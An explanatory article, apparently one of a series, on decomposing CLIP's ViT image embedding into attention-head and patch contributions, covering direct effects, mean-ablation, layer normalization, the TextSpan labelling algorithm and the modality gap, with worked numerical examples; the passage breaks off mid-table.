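# Decomposing CLIP's image embedding into attention heads and image patches

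## What CLIP's image encoder does and why its output can be taken apart

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI announced in early 2021. One network, the image encoder, turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. The other, the text encoder, turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Because the two vectors are in the same space, a short calculation gives a score for how well the picture and the sentence match. People use CLIP to classify and segment images and to steer image generators.

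The vector for a picture is its *image embedding*. Its numbers are unlabeled, so the embedding alone doesn't show which properties of the picture it records or which part of the network supplied each one. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, showed that for one family of CLIP models the image embedding is a sum of many vectors, each from a known component of the network and a known square of the picture. Each of these vectors can be compared with text in the same way as the whole embedding. This works because of how CLIP was trained and how its image encoder is built.

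### Training on captions and classifying without examples

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. They first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly, so they switched to the easier task of matching the N images in a batch to their N captions. Training adjusts the image encoder and the text encoder so that the N correct pairings score high and the N² − N wrong ones score low. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, which gave more than a billion wrong pairings per step.

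The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries), and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Because the score depends only on direction, the vector for a description is best thought of as a *text direction*. Training compares each true pair with the wrong pairs in its batch, so a single score means little unless it is compared with others.

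This is enough to build a classifier without any labelled pictures, which is called zero-shot classification. Each class name goes into a template such as "An image of a Chihuahua", the text encoder embeds the resulting sentences, and the classifier chooses the class whose text direction has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. In an invented three-dimensional example, a photograph has the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0), the text direction for "An image of a Chihuahua" is (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the one for "An image of a tabby cat" is (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine equals the inner product, which is 0.96 for the Chihuahua and 0.48 for the cat, and the classifier picks the Chihuahua. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition with 1,000 classes, Radford and colleagues used this method to match the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using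 any of the 1.28 million labelled images that network was trained on.

### Inside the vision transformer

Radford and colleagues built five image encoders as ResNets, an older convolutional design, and three as vision transformers. The decomposition applies to the vision transformers, which follow the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). The later work most often uses ViT-L/14, where L stands for "large" and 14 is the side of a patch in pixels.

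The encoder divides the picture into non-overlapping square patches. In ViT-L/14 there are 256 of them, in a 16 by 16 grid. A learned matrix turns each patch's pixels into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the encoder adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. The result is a *patch token*, which the encoder updates many times but which keeps its place in the grid. The encoder also processes one extra token, the *class token*. It starts from a learned vector that is the same for every picture, so it initially holds no information about the picture. Its final state becomes the image embedding.

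The tokens pass through 24 layers, each with an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Information moves between tokens only in the attention blocks. Each attention block in ViT-L/14 has 16 heads that work in parallel, for a total of 384. For the class token, a head first computes a weight for every token, including the class token itself. The weights are positive and sum to 1. The head then multiplies each token's vector by a learned matrix and takes the weighted sum of the results. Separate parts of a head's learned parameters determine which tokens get weight and what the head copies from them. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) writes out CLIP's heads in terms of these two parts.

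An MLP works on one token at a time. In a vision transformer of this size, it has 4,096 hidden units, called *neurons*. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the token's entries and passes it through a non-linear function. It then scales its fixed output vector by the function's value and adds it to the MLP's output. The MLPs can transform the information in the class token but can't bring in information from the patches, so all the information about the image in the embedding must have reached the class token through attention heads.

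Each of the two blocks computes an update and adds it to the tokens' current values. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the encoder normalizes the class token's state and multiplies it by a projection matrix, which reduces it from 1,024 dimensions to the 768 of the space shared with text.

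### Three properties that allow the decomposition

*Layers add to a running sum.* The final state of the class token equals its starting vector plus everything that the attention blocks and MLPs added to it. The projection is linear, so projecting this sum gives the same vector as projecting each part and then summing. Some earlier contrastive systems used a non-linear function at this point, which cannot be applied to each part separately in this way. Radford and colleagues left it out after noticing no difference in training efficiency. The normalization just before the projection requires some extra calculation, but the result can still be written as a sum. ResNets also have residual connections, but as Elhage and colleagues point out, they apply non-linear functions to the running sum itself, so their outputs cannot be separated as cleanly.

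Attention is a weighted sum over tokens, so each head adds to the class token one term for the class token itself and one for each patch. The outputs of the heads in a block also add up. Code usually joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies the long vector by a single output matrix, but Elhage and colleagues showed that splitting this matrix into one piece per head and summing the heads' separate outputs gives the same result. ViT-L/14 therefore has a separate term for each combination of its 384 heads and 257 tokens, or nearly 99,000 terms per image. Summing one head's terms over all tokens gives its *head contribution*, and summing one patch's terms over all heads gives its *patch contribution*.

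*The output space has text in it.* After projection every term is a vector in the shared space, so it has an inner product with any text direction. Inner products also distribute over sums, which means that the match between a picture and a sentence splits into parts exactly as the embedding does. Take the invented photograph again, and suppose that its embedding is the sum of contributions from two heads, A and B:

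| | Vector | Inner product with "Chihuahua" | Inner product with "tabby cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (0.6, 0, 0) | 0.48 | 0 |
| Head B | (0, 0.8, 0) | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Image embedding | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 0.48 |

Head B raises both scores equally, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. The Chihuahua scores higher entirely because of head A.

The decomposition is exact, but that does not guarantee that its parts are meaningful. CLIP was trained to match captions with whole image embeddings, and this objective did not require a single head's contribution to correspond to any description a person would recognize. Most of the work on the decomposition consists of testing empirically whether it does.

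### Direct effects, indirect effects and mean-ablation

A component in an early layer can influence the image embedding in two ways. Its *direct effect* comes from its own output, which stays in the class token's running sum until the end, when the projection carries it into the embedding. Its *indirect effect* comes through later layers, which take the running sum as input, so the component's output changes what they compute and add to the sum. The decomposition covers only direct effects, and Gandelsman and colleagues list this among its limitations.

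To measure a head's direct effect, *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of language models, runs the network as usual and replaces the head's output with a substitute only at the very end, where the change can't affect later layers. Replacing the output at the head's own layer and recomputing the rest of the network gives the total effect, which also includes the head's indirect effect through later layers. The total can differ a good deal from the direct effect, because later layers may amplify the change or compensate for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which defines direct, indirect and total effects for transformers, reports such compensation, called self-repair, in language models.

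The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that the final state of the stream is the sum of what all the layers added, but that changing an early layer also changes every later term in non-linear ways, so the original list of terms no longer applies. The decomposition of CLIP is still accurate for one image on one run of the encoder, but a small direct contribution doesn't prove that a component does nothing. An MLP in the third layer could add almost nothing to the embedding directly and still change the patch tokens in ways that a head in the twenty-second layer depends on.

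The choice of substitute also affects the result. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, with no reason to expect it to be neutral for the network. A head may add the same large vector for every picture, and zeroing the head deletes that constant too. *Mean-ablation* instead replaces a component's contribution with its average over a set of images. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes this as deleting the information that varies across the set and keeping what is constant. In the example above, if head A's average over many photographs were (0.3, 0, 0.3), it would add 0.24 to each class's score, and the two classes would tie at 0.72.

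The definition of the ablation has to specify which images are averaged, because that determines what the ablation removes. If every image shows a bird, the average still contains what the component encodes about birds in general, so the ablation doesn't remove it. Gandelsman and colleagues average over the ImageNet validation set. They replace the direct contributions with these averages and measure how far zero-shot accuracy falls.

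### Where the method comes from

Researchers were using tools made for a network's output to read its intermediate states before the work on CLIP. A language model ends with an "unembedding" matrix that turns its final vector into probabilities for the next word. In 2020 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist applied that matrix to the vectors in the middle layers of GPT-2, a method called the logit lens, and often got sensible guesses at the next word well before the last layer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, classes the logit lens as a measure of direct effect and adds that measuring indirect effects requires intervening on the running model. CLIP's text directions do roughly the same job for the image encoder as the unembedding matrix does for a language model, except that a researcher can write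 any description without being limited to a fixed vocabulary.

Elhage and colleagues worked out the algebra of independent attention heads that add their outputs to a common stream. They used toy language models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and acknowledged that they had made much less progress with MLPs. The algebra of the attention blocks applies unchanged to a 24-layer image encoder, but the encoder may be harder to interpret than their small models.

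Work on CLIP itself began with single neurons. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined a ResNet version of CLIP and found neurons that respond to one subject in several forms. The best known responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. According to OpenAI's account of the study, CLIP could often recognize that a photograph came from San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information lay in a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated shape. Gandelsman and colleagues look for directions from the start and use CLIP's own text encoder to name them. Their paper appeared in October 2023, and its project page lists it as an oral presentation at ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference.

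The decomposition differs from a saliency heatmap, the more familiar way to explain an image model. A heatmap gives each region of the picture a single number for how much it mattered to a chosen output, such as the score for "Chihuahua". Gandelsman and colleagues object that such a map cannot show the effect of a property with no particular location, such as an object's size or shape, and that it leaves the steps between picture and output unexplained. CLIP's score also depends on a picture and a text together, and *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that standard saliency methods, which consider one input at a time, can mislead for a model trained in this way. The decomposition gives vectors instead of single numbers, so researchers can compare each vector with a description chosen afterwards, trace it to a head as well as a patch, and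 remove it from the sum to see what changes. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) relies on this to audit ViT-L/14 head by head, which a map of image regions would not allow.

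## Splitting the image embedding into a sum and choosing which terms to study

Gandelsman and colleagues get the sum by following the class token through the encoder and recording everything the layers add to it. They first split the image embedding into one term per block, then split each attention block's term by head and by token. Neither step needs training or approximation, but the normalization at the end of the encoder complicates the result, and most of the terms have little direct effect on classification.

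### One term per block

Let Z^l stand for all the tokens after layer l, arranged as a table with one column per token. Column 0 is the class token and columns 1 to N are the patch tokens. Each layer updates the table twice:

Ẑ^l = Z^(l−1) + MSA^l(Z^(l−1))

Z^l = Ẑ^l + MLP^l(Ẑ^l)

MSA, for multi-head self-attention, is the attention block. (The formulas number the layers from 1 to L, whereas names such as L22H8 count from zero, so L22H8 is in the 23rd layer.)

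Only column 0 reaches the output. Write z₀^l for the class token's state after layer l, a^l for what the attention block of layer l adds to it, and m^l for what the MLP adds. After one layer the state is

z₀^1 = z₀^0 + a^1 + m^1

and after two layers it is

z₀^2 = z₀^0 + a^1 + m^1 + a^2 + m^2

Every further layer appends two more vectors. Multiplying the final state by the projection matrix P, which is linear, gives

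image embedding = P z₀^0 + (P a^1 + … + P a^L) + (P m^1 + … + P m^L)

For ViT-L/14, the sum has 1 + 24 + 24 = 49 terms, each a vector of 768 numbers. The first term, P z₀^0, comes from the class token's fixed starting vector, so it can't help distinguish images.

### One term per head and token

The attention terms split further. Write α(i, l, h) for the weight that head h in layer l gives to token i on behalf of the class token, and W_VO(l, h) for the head's learned matrix. Then

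a^l = Σ_h Σ_i α(i, l, h) · W_VO(l, h) · z_i^(l−1)

Applying P to a single entry of this double sum gives the smallest unit of the decomposition:

c(i, l, h) = P · α(i, l, h) · W_VO(l, h) · z_i^(l−1)

Read from right to left, the formula starts with token i's value after the previous layer, a vector of 1,024 numbers. The matrix W_VO selects and transforms the part of the token that this head copies. The weight α scales the result by the class token's attention to token i, and P maps it into the space shared with text. In ViT-L/14, W_VO is the product of a matrix that compresses the token to 64 numbers and another that expands those 64 back to 1,024. So, apart from a constant, everything a head adds to the 768-dimensional embedding lies in a space of at most 64 dimensions.

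An attention head's output isn't a linear function of the image, because the weights α depend on the tokens. The decomposition treats the weights from one run of the encoder as fixed numbers. A different image gives different weights and a different set of terms.

The units c(i, l, h) form a three-way table indexed by token, layer and head, and a researcher can sum over whichever index is not of interest:

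head contribution: c_head(l, h) = Σ_i c(i, l, h)

patch contribution: c_token(i) = Σ_l Σ_h c(i, l, h)

Summing the head contributions gives the same vector as summing the token contributions, because both sums run over the same units in a different order. Storing only the sums saves a lot of space. For one picture, the 98,688 units from ViT-L/14 take about 300 megabytes at 32-bit precision, while the 384 head contributions take 1.2 megabytes.

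The attention blocks and MLPs in CLIP also contain learned bias vectors, which the formulas above omit. An implementation has to include these in one term or another for the sum to equal the embedding. A simple check is to add up all the terms and compare the result with the encoder's output, which it should match up to rounding error.

### A worked example

An invented encoder has one layer, two heads, two patches and a two-dimensional shared space. Neither head gives any weight to the class token. Head A gives patch 1 a weight of 0.8 and patch 2 a weight of 0.2. Multiplying by head A's W_VO and then P turns patch 1 into (2.5, 0) and patch 2 into (0, 2.5). Head A adds 0.8 × (2.5, 0) = (2, 0) from patch 1 and 0.2 × (0, 2.5) = (0, 0.5) from patch 2. Head B divides its attention equally between the patches and adds (0.5, 0) from patch 1 and (0, 1) from patch 2. The text direction is (0.6, 0.8).

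| | From patch 1 | From patch 2 | Head contribution | Inner product with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (2, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) | 1.6 |
| Head B | (0.5, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) | 1.1 |
| Patch contribution | (2.5, 0) | (0, 1.5) | (2.5, 1.5) | 2.7 |
| Inner product with text | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 | |

The score of 2.7 splits into 1.6 + 1.1 by head and 1.5 + 1.2 by patch. These totals don't show how much each pair of head and patch contributes. Patch 1 contributes only 0.3 more than patch 2, but the term for head A and patch 1 contributes 1.2 of the 2.7, more than any other term.

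CLIP compares pictures and texts by cosine similarity, so we still have to divide the inner product by the length of the embedding (2.5, 1.5), which is about 2.92. This changes the inner product from 2.7 to 0.93 and the heads' shares to 0.55 and 0.38. For a single picture, we divide every part and every text's score by the same length, so their order doesn't change.

The size of a contribution depends on the text description. For a second text direction, (0, 1), the same vectors give 0.5 + 1 when split by head and 0 + 1.5 when split by patch. Head B now contributes more than head A, and patch 1 contributes nothing.

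### Layer normalization

The encoder normalizes tokens in two places, one of which is the input to each attention block and MLP. The sum still holds with this normalization, because it includes only the outputs of these blocks. The only change is that the formula for c(i, l, h) must use the normalized version of the token z_i^(l−1).

The other place is the end of the encoder, just before the projection, and here the normalization acts on the running sum itself. Let x be the final state of the class token, μ the mean of its 1,024 entries and σ their standard deviation. Layer normalization subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned number (the vector γ) and adds a learned offset (the vector β). Gandelsman and colleagues rearrange this into a part that multiplies x and a part that does not:

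LN(x) = [γ / √(σ² + ε)] · x − [μγ / √(σ² + ε) − β]

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the multiplications are entry by entry. The scaling in the first bracket varies from picture to picture because σ depends on all of x. Gandelsman and colleagues run the encoder on a picture, record μ and σ for that picture, and then treat them as known numbers. They absorb the first bracket into P, so every term gets the same scaling. The second bracket is a single constant vector for the picture, and they divide it equally among the units c(i, l, h).

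The equal division is a convention. Subtracting each term's own mean instead would give the same total, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Equal division gives every patch the same share of the constant, so it doesn't affect how patches rank for a given description. But the choice of convention can change the sign of a patch's score when it is near zero, so it is better to compare scores with each other than with zero.

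With these adjustments the sum is exact for the picture that produced it, but subtracting a term doesn't necessarily show what the encoder would have produced without it. Suppose the final state is the sum of two vectors, a = (3, −3, 3, −3) and b = (4, 4, −4, −4), ignoring γ, β and ε. Their sum is (7, 1, −1, −7), with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The decomposition divides both vectors by 5, so b contributes (0.8, 0.8, −0.8, −0.8). If a is removed and the state is normalized again, b is divided by its own standard deviation, 4, and contributes (1, 1, −1, −1). Its contribution grows by a quarter, although b is the same.

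This effect is substantial in language models. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that in GPT-2 Small, estimates of a head's direct effect that keep the recorded scale differ by about 50% on average from the actual effect of removing the head. The change in scale can also look like self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a missing component. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* attributes possibly 30% of the self-repair of direct effects to the normalization factor alone.

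These figures don't carry over directly to CLIP, and there is reason to expect zero-shot classification to suffer less, because cosine similarity ignores length. In the example, (0.8, 0.8, −0.8, −0.8) and (1, 1, −1, −1) point the same way, so they would have identical cosines with every text. Keeping the old scale can change the ranking of classes only through the parts of the embedding that the scale does not multiply, chiefly the offset β after projection. Raw inner products depend on length, so in the example they would all be a fifth too small.

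The paper by Gandelsman and colleagues doesn't specify whether its ablations keep the recorded scale or compute a new one. They probably keep the scale from the intact run, because they replace terms in the sum and those terms already include the scale. Anyone reproducing the numbers should settle this first, and could run the ablations both ways to see how much it matters.

### Which terms affect classification

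Gandelsman and colleagues measured direct effects in three encoders from OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation of CLIP. From smallest to largest, they are ViT-B/16, which uses patches 16 pixels wide, ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14. All three were trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images, so their weights are not the ones OpenAI released. A head number such as L22H8 refers to the OpenCLIP version of ViT-L/14.

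The researchers mean-ablated the direct contributions of whole groups of components at once. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet in percent.

| Encoder | Intact | All MLP terms ablated | Class token's attention terms ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 69.37 | 67.32 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 74.38 | 73.87 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 76.89 | 76.29 |

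Ablating all 24 MLP terms at once lowers ViT-L/14's accuracy by only 1.13 percentage points. The drop is 1.65 points for ViT-H/14 and 3.18 for ViT-B/16. Gandelsman and colleagues call the MLPs' direct effect negligible, which fits ViT-L/14 better than ViT-B/16, where the drop is almost three times as large.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the attention blocks cumulatively. They ablated the first block, then the first two, then the first three, and so on, and recorded the accuracy each time. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four blocks, and then it dropped sharply. In ViT-L/14 these are layers 20 to 23, counted from zero, and they contain 64 of the 384 heads. The researchers restrict the rest of their analysis of heads to these 64, which reduces the number of head-and-token units to examine from 98,688 to 16,448.

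A cumulative test shows that the early blocks' direct contributions are not needed as long as the late ones are in place. The early contributions could still contain information about the picture that the late blocks also supply. The test also doesn't rank the last four blocks against each other, because it ablates each one only together with all the blocks before it.

The table's class token column covers the units with i = 0, which come from the class token's attention to itself. They are separate from P z₀^0, the fixed starting term. By the later layers the class token has collected much information about the image, and a head that attends to it copies some of that information back in. No image patch corresponds to the class token, so a map of patch contributions would have missed much of what the embedding contains if these units had mattered greatly. Ablating them lowers accuracy by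 between 0.85 and 1.06 points, and Gandelsman and colleagues leave them out when they map patches.

The accuracy losses aren't additive. In ViT-L/14 the separate ablations lower accuracy by 1.13 and 0.87 points, but the joint ablation lowers it by 1.38, not 2.00. In ViT-B/16 accuracy is 0.28 points higher with both sets of terms ablated than with only the MLP terms ablated. An ablation can raise accuracy when the variation it removes was pushing some images toward the wrong class. Differences of a few tenths of a point are therefore a poor basis for ranking components.

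A different experiment in the same paper suggests that ViT-L/14 can do without the MLPs and the early attention blocks together, as well as separately. To test their text labels, the researchers ablated all the MLPs and all but the last four attention blocks at once, and also restricted the remaining heads to directions named by text. Accuracy stayed within 2.5 points of the intact encoder's.

When Gandelsman and colleagues turn to patches, they write the image embedding as equal to the sum of its token contributions, but that sum omits the MLP terms and the starting term. The formula on their project page also starts its count at the first patch, so it omits the class token's own units. Only the full sum is exact, but the ablations justify using the shorter versions as approximations for classifying ImageNet pictures.

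That qualification matters because ImageNet accuracy changes only when a different class comes out on top. A component could encode the lighting, the number of objects or the mood of a scene and still seem unimportant in this test, because it barely affects the choice among 1,000 object classes. To study such properties, it would be better to repeat the ablation on a task that depends on them. It would also be better to repeat it when studying a different encoder, where the direct effects may be spread over other layers.

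### Why a small direct effect does not make a component unimportant

The ablation removes the MLPs' terms from the sum but leaves their indirect effects in place, including all their changes to the tokens that later heads take as input. This helps explain why the encoder can do almost as well without those terms, even though MLPs make up a large part of it.

The algebra makes this visible. The unit c(i, l, h) contains the token z_i^(l−1), and that token is itself a running sum of its starting vector and everything that earlier layers added to it. If m_i^k is what the MLP of an earlier layer k added to token i, then, setting aside the normalization at the head's input, the unit contains the piece

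P · α(i, l, h) · W_VO(l, h) · m_i^k

The decomposition counts this piece as part of the head's contribution because the head was the last component to process it. In the worked example, head A adds (2, 0) from patch 1, which contributes 1.2 of the total score of 2.7. If an MLP in an earlier layer had written all the information that head A copies from that patch, the decomposition would still attribute the 1.2 to head A and patch 1, and nothing to the MLP. But deleting the MLP's output and running the encoder again would remove the 1.2, even if all the attention weights stayed the same. In practice the weights would probably change too, since heads compute them from the same tokens.

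The sum has no separate term for an MLP's effect on patch tokens, because it tracks only the class token. A component can also change the class token without directly adding anything to the embedding, apart from a change in the normalization scale. This is because the projection in ViT-L/14 reduces 1,024 dimensions to 768, which removes at least 256 independent directions. Later layers can still use changes in those directions.

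Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) conclude in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* that direct effects fail to capture what individual neurons do, and they instead trace each neuron's influence through the later attention heads. Direct effects similarly miss what the early attention blocks do. These blocks move information between patches long before a late head copies it to the class token, and the cumulative ablation leaves that movement intact. A head's contribution in the last four layers therefore shows which head delivered some information to the embedding, but that information may have been computed many layers earlier.

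The MLP in the final layer is the exception because no attention block or MLP comes after it. It has no indirect effect, so the ablation measures its full effect except for its influence on the normalization scale.

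## Labelling a head with text

Gandelsman and colleagues wrote an algorithm, TextSpan, to describe in words how the contribution of each of the 64 heads in ViT-L/14's last four layers changes from picture to picture. Given a long list of candidate texts and one head's contributions for many pictures, it returns a short list of texts whose directions account for most of the variation. It uses variation because a head that adds the same vector to every picture's embedding can't help tell pictures apart.

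### How TextSpan chooses texts

TextSpan takes three inputs: the head contributions c_1, …, c_K for K pictures, each a vector of 768 numbers; the *description pool*, a list of M candidate texts with their text directions; and m, the number of texts to return.

The goal is a set T of m texts that explains as much of the head's variance as possible:

V(T) = (1/K) Σ_k ‖Proj_T(c_k − c_avg)‖²

Here c_avg is the head's average contribution, and Proj_T projects a vector onto the span of the text directions in T. V(T) divided by the head's total variance is the share of the variance that the texts explain.

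Nobody could search for the best set directly. A pool of 3,498 texts contains roughly 10^130 different sets of 60. TextSpan instead picks one text at a time:

1. Project every text direction onto the space that the head's contributions occupy, which discards whatever the head cannot produce.
2. For each text, compute the inner product with every contribution and take the variance of the K results.
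3. Choose the text with the largest variance.
4. Remove the chosen direction from all the contributions and from all the remaining texts, then return to step 2 until there are m texts.

If r is the chosen direction, step 4 replaces each vector v by

v − (v · r / ‖r‖²) r

which is at right angles to r. Removing r from the contributions stops TextSpan from finding the same variation twice. Once it has chosen "red", for example, "scarlet" has little left to explain.

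TextSpan removes r from the texts so that, when it later chooses one of them, it subtracts only the part of that text that is new. This doesn't change the scores in the next round. The remaining contributions have no component along r, so their inner product with a text is the same whether or not the text still has one.

TextSpan resembles principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way to find the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. PCA can use any direction in the space and has an exact solution, so no set of m texts can explain more variance than its first m directions. TextSpan is limited to directions that already have a text description, which PCA's directions lack, so it usually explains less variance.

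Variance also doesn't depend on sign, so a label names only one end of an axis. A head can get the label "red" because its contributions point toward "red" for some pictures and strongly away from it for others.

### A worked example

In a made-up example, a head contributes (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) to the embeddings of four images. These contributions average to zero, and their total variance is 9 + 1 = 10. The pool has three texts.

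| Text | Direction | Inner products with the four contributions | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | (1, 0) | 3, 3, −3, −3 | 9 |
| "round" | (0, 1) | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 |
| "red ball" | (0.8, 0.6) | 3, 1.8, −1.8, −3 | 6.12 |

TextSpan chooses "red", which explains 90% of the variance. Removing that direction leaves contributions of (0, 1) and (0, −1), twice each. "Round" is still (0, 1), but "red ball" becomes (0, 0.6). The two texts now point in the same direction, so either would explain the remaining 10%. TextSpan chooses "round" only because its remaining vector is longer, which gives it a variance of 1, compared with 0.6² = 0.36 for "red ball".

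If the algorithm rescaled the leftover texts to length 1 before each round, the two texts would tie. The printed algorithm does not rescale them, so it departs slightly from its own objective. The amount a text would add to V(T) is its score divided by the square of its leftover length. TextSpan therefore sometimes picks a text that has kept more of its length over one that would explain more variance.

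Without rescaling, the algorithm favors texts whose vectors keep more of their original length, which is reasonable when the aim is to produce names. If only a tenth of a text vector's length remains, the original sentence describes the remainder poorly. Rescaling would explain more variance per text but produce more of these poor names. The choice can change every label after the first, so anyone reimplementing the algorithm should state which version they use and check it against the released code.

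TextSpan can describe a head badly when the pool lacks the right text. Without "red" in the example's pool, TextSpan chooses "red ball" first, which explains 61% of the variance, while PCA would still find the direction (1, 0) and explain 90%. Removing the "red ball" component from "round" leaves (−0.48, 0.64), and this direction explains the other 39%. The two labels together account for all the variance, as "red" and "round" did, but they are misleading. The first suggests that the head detects balls, and the second belongs to a direction that points partly away from red, which the word "round" doesn't convey.

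Later labels are less reliable than the first because each is a whole sentence attached to what remains of its vector after TextSpan has subtracted the earlier directions. This may explain some of the odd entries in otherwise uniform lists. For example, the top five texts for L21H7 are a pin, a thimble, a bookmark, "Picture taken in Rwanda" and a pen. The Rwanda text came fourth, after TextSpan had removed three directions from its vector. A list of labels is easier to judge if it includes the share of variance each label adds, since a fourth label that adds 1% deserves little attention.

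The objective subtracts the average contribution, but the printed algorithm does not. This hardly affects which texts the algorithm chooses, because a constant has no variance. However, the reconstructed contributions keep only the part of the average that lies along the chosen texts. With few texts, much of the average could be lost, which would shift the classifier's scores. Subtracting the average at the start and adding it back at the end avoids this problem.

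### Where the candidate texts come from

TextSpan can only return what is in the pool. Gandelsman and colleagues compared four:

| Pool | Size | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| General descriptions | 3,498 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), with additions requested by hand |
| Class-specific descriptions | 28,767 | ChatGPT, prompted once for each ImageNet class |
| Common words | 3,498 | The most frequent English words in a large Google text corpus |
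| Random vectors | 3,498 | Numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution, with no text |

They used the general descriptions for the published head labels. They prompted ChatGPT for short, generic characteristics that could apply to many kinds of picture, giving examples such as "An image with cold green tones" and "Warm indoor scene". They also told it not to join two concepts with "or" or "and". In the worked example, this rule favors a pool with "red" and "round" over one with "red ball". The drawback is that a head that encodes a combination has no single text to match it.

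After looking at the first results, the researchers asked ChatGPT for more texts of the kinds they had already seen, such as colors and letters. This makes the labels for those heads more precise, but it also makes the heads look more specialized. All five of L22H8's top labels are letters, for example, which couldn't happen if the pool had only one sentence about letters. A property that neither ChatGPT nor the researchers thought of can't appear as a label. The number of heads with a clear role therefore depends partly on which themes the researchers chose to expand. Gandelsman and colleagues list gaps in the pool as one possible reason why some heads have no clear role.

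The pool also contains garbled text. The first label for L20H3 is printed as "Intrica wood carvingte", presumably scrambled from "Intricate wood carving". CLIP's text encoder produces a vector for any string, and TextSpan selects texts by their vectors alone, so it can choose a nonsensical one. Reading the pool beforehand would catch cases like this.

For the class-specific pool, the researchers gave ChatGPT the name of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and asked for 40 characteristics that hold for almost all pictures of that class, without mentioning the name. This produced 28,767 distinct sentences out of a possible 40,000.

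### What the accuracy test shows

To check that the chosen texts capture what the heads contribute, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each of the 64 head contributions with its projection onto that head's texts and mean-ablated all the other terms. They tried 10 to 60 texts per head, in steps of 10. With 60, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact encoder.

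Mean-ablating the MLP terms alone lowers accuracy by 1.13 points, so part of that 2.48-point loss probably doesn't come from the texts. The projection therefore loses very little that matters for ImageNet. The researchers describe this as approximating a 768-dimensional vector in a 60-dimensional space that we can interpret through text.

The reduction is much less impressive than those two numbers make it look, because a head's contributions, apart from a constant, already occupy only 64 dimensions. TextSpan first projects the texts onto that space, so 60 texts with independent directions cover 60 of its 64 dimensions. With 64 such texts, the reconstruction would be perfect apart from the constant, regardless of what the texts said. High accuracy at 60 texts is therefore close to guaranteed and is almost no evidence that the labels are right.

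More generally, accuracy can't be used to choose between sets of names that span the same space, because the projection depends only on that space. Many different sets of texts span the same space. In the worked example, "red" and "round" reproduce the head's contributions exactly, and so do "red ball" and "round", so every accuracy test would give both pairs the same result.

The comparison between pools is better evidence, particularly with few texts per head, where the choice of directions matters more. The general descriptions gave higher accuracy than common words or random vectors at every number of texts tested, so the directions along which the heads vary are closer to descriptions of images than chance would produce. This supports using text to describe the heads as a group, though it doesn't confirm any particular label. The advantage over common words is hard to interpret because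 they differ from the ChatGPT sentences in form as well as content. A word such as "the" describes no image property, and CLIP learned from captions.

The class-specific pool gave higher accuracy than the general one when there were few texts per head, and about the same accuracy with 60. The early advantage is expected, because the class-specific pool is eight times larger, which gives TextSpan more directions to choose from, and because ChatGPT wrote its texts to describe the classes used in the test. Repeating the comparison with 3,498 randomly chosen class-specific texts, to match the size of the general pool, would test whether content or size made the difference.

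Another useful control would be to project each head onto the texts chosen for a different head. If accuracy with ten texts per head then fell sharply, the labels would at least be specific to their heads. Showing that a label is correct requires looking at images, for example to see whether those that score highest along "An isosceles triangle" contain triangles.

### The modality gap

TextSpan compares vectors from CLIP's image encoder with vectors from its text encoder. However, in *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed that image embeddings lie in one narrow region of the shared space and text embeddings in another. They called the distance between them the *modality gap*. The gap exists before training because two networks with different random weights send their outputs to different regions, and contrastive training does not close it.

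The gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings does little harm in zero-shot classification, where the classifier compares several texts for the same picture and uses only the differences between them. It does more harm when a researcher labels a vector with the text that has the highest inner product with it. A large part of each image embedding is the same for all pictures, and this constant part can determine which text is chosen.

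Suppose that the invented head also adds (0, 10) for every picture. Its contributions are now (3, 11), (3, 9), (−3, 11) and (−3, 9). For all four, "round" has the highest inner product:

| Contribution | "red" | "round" | "red ball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 11) | 3 | 11 | 9 |
| (3, 9) | 3 | 9 | 7.8 |
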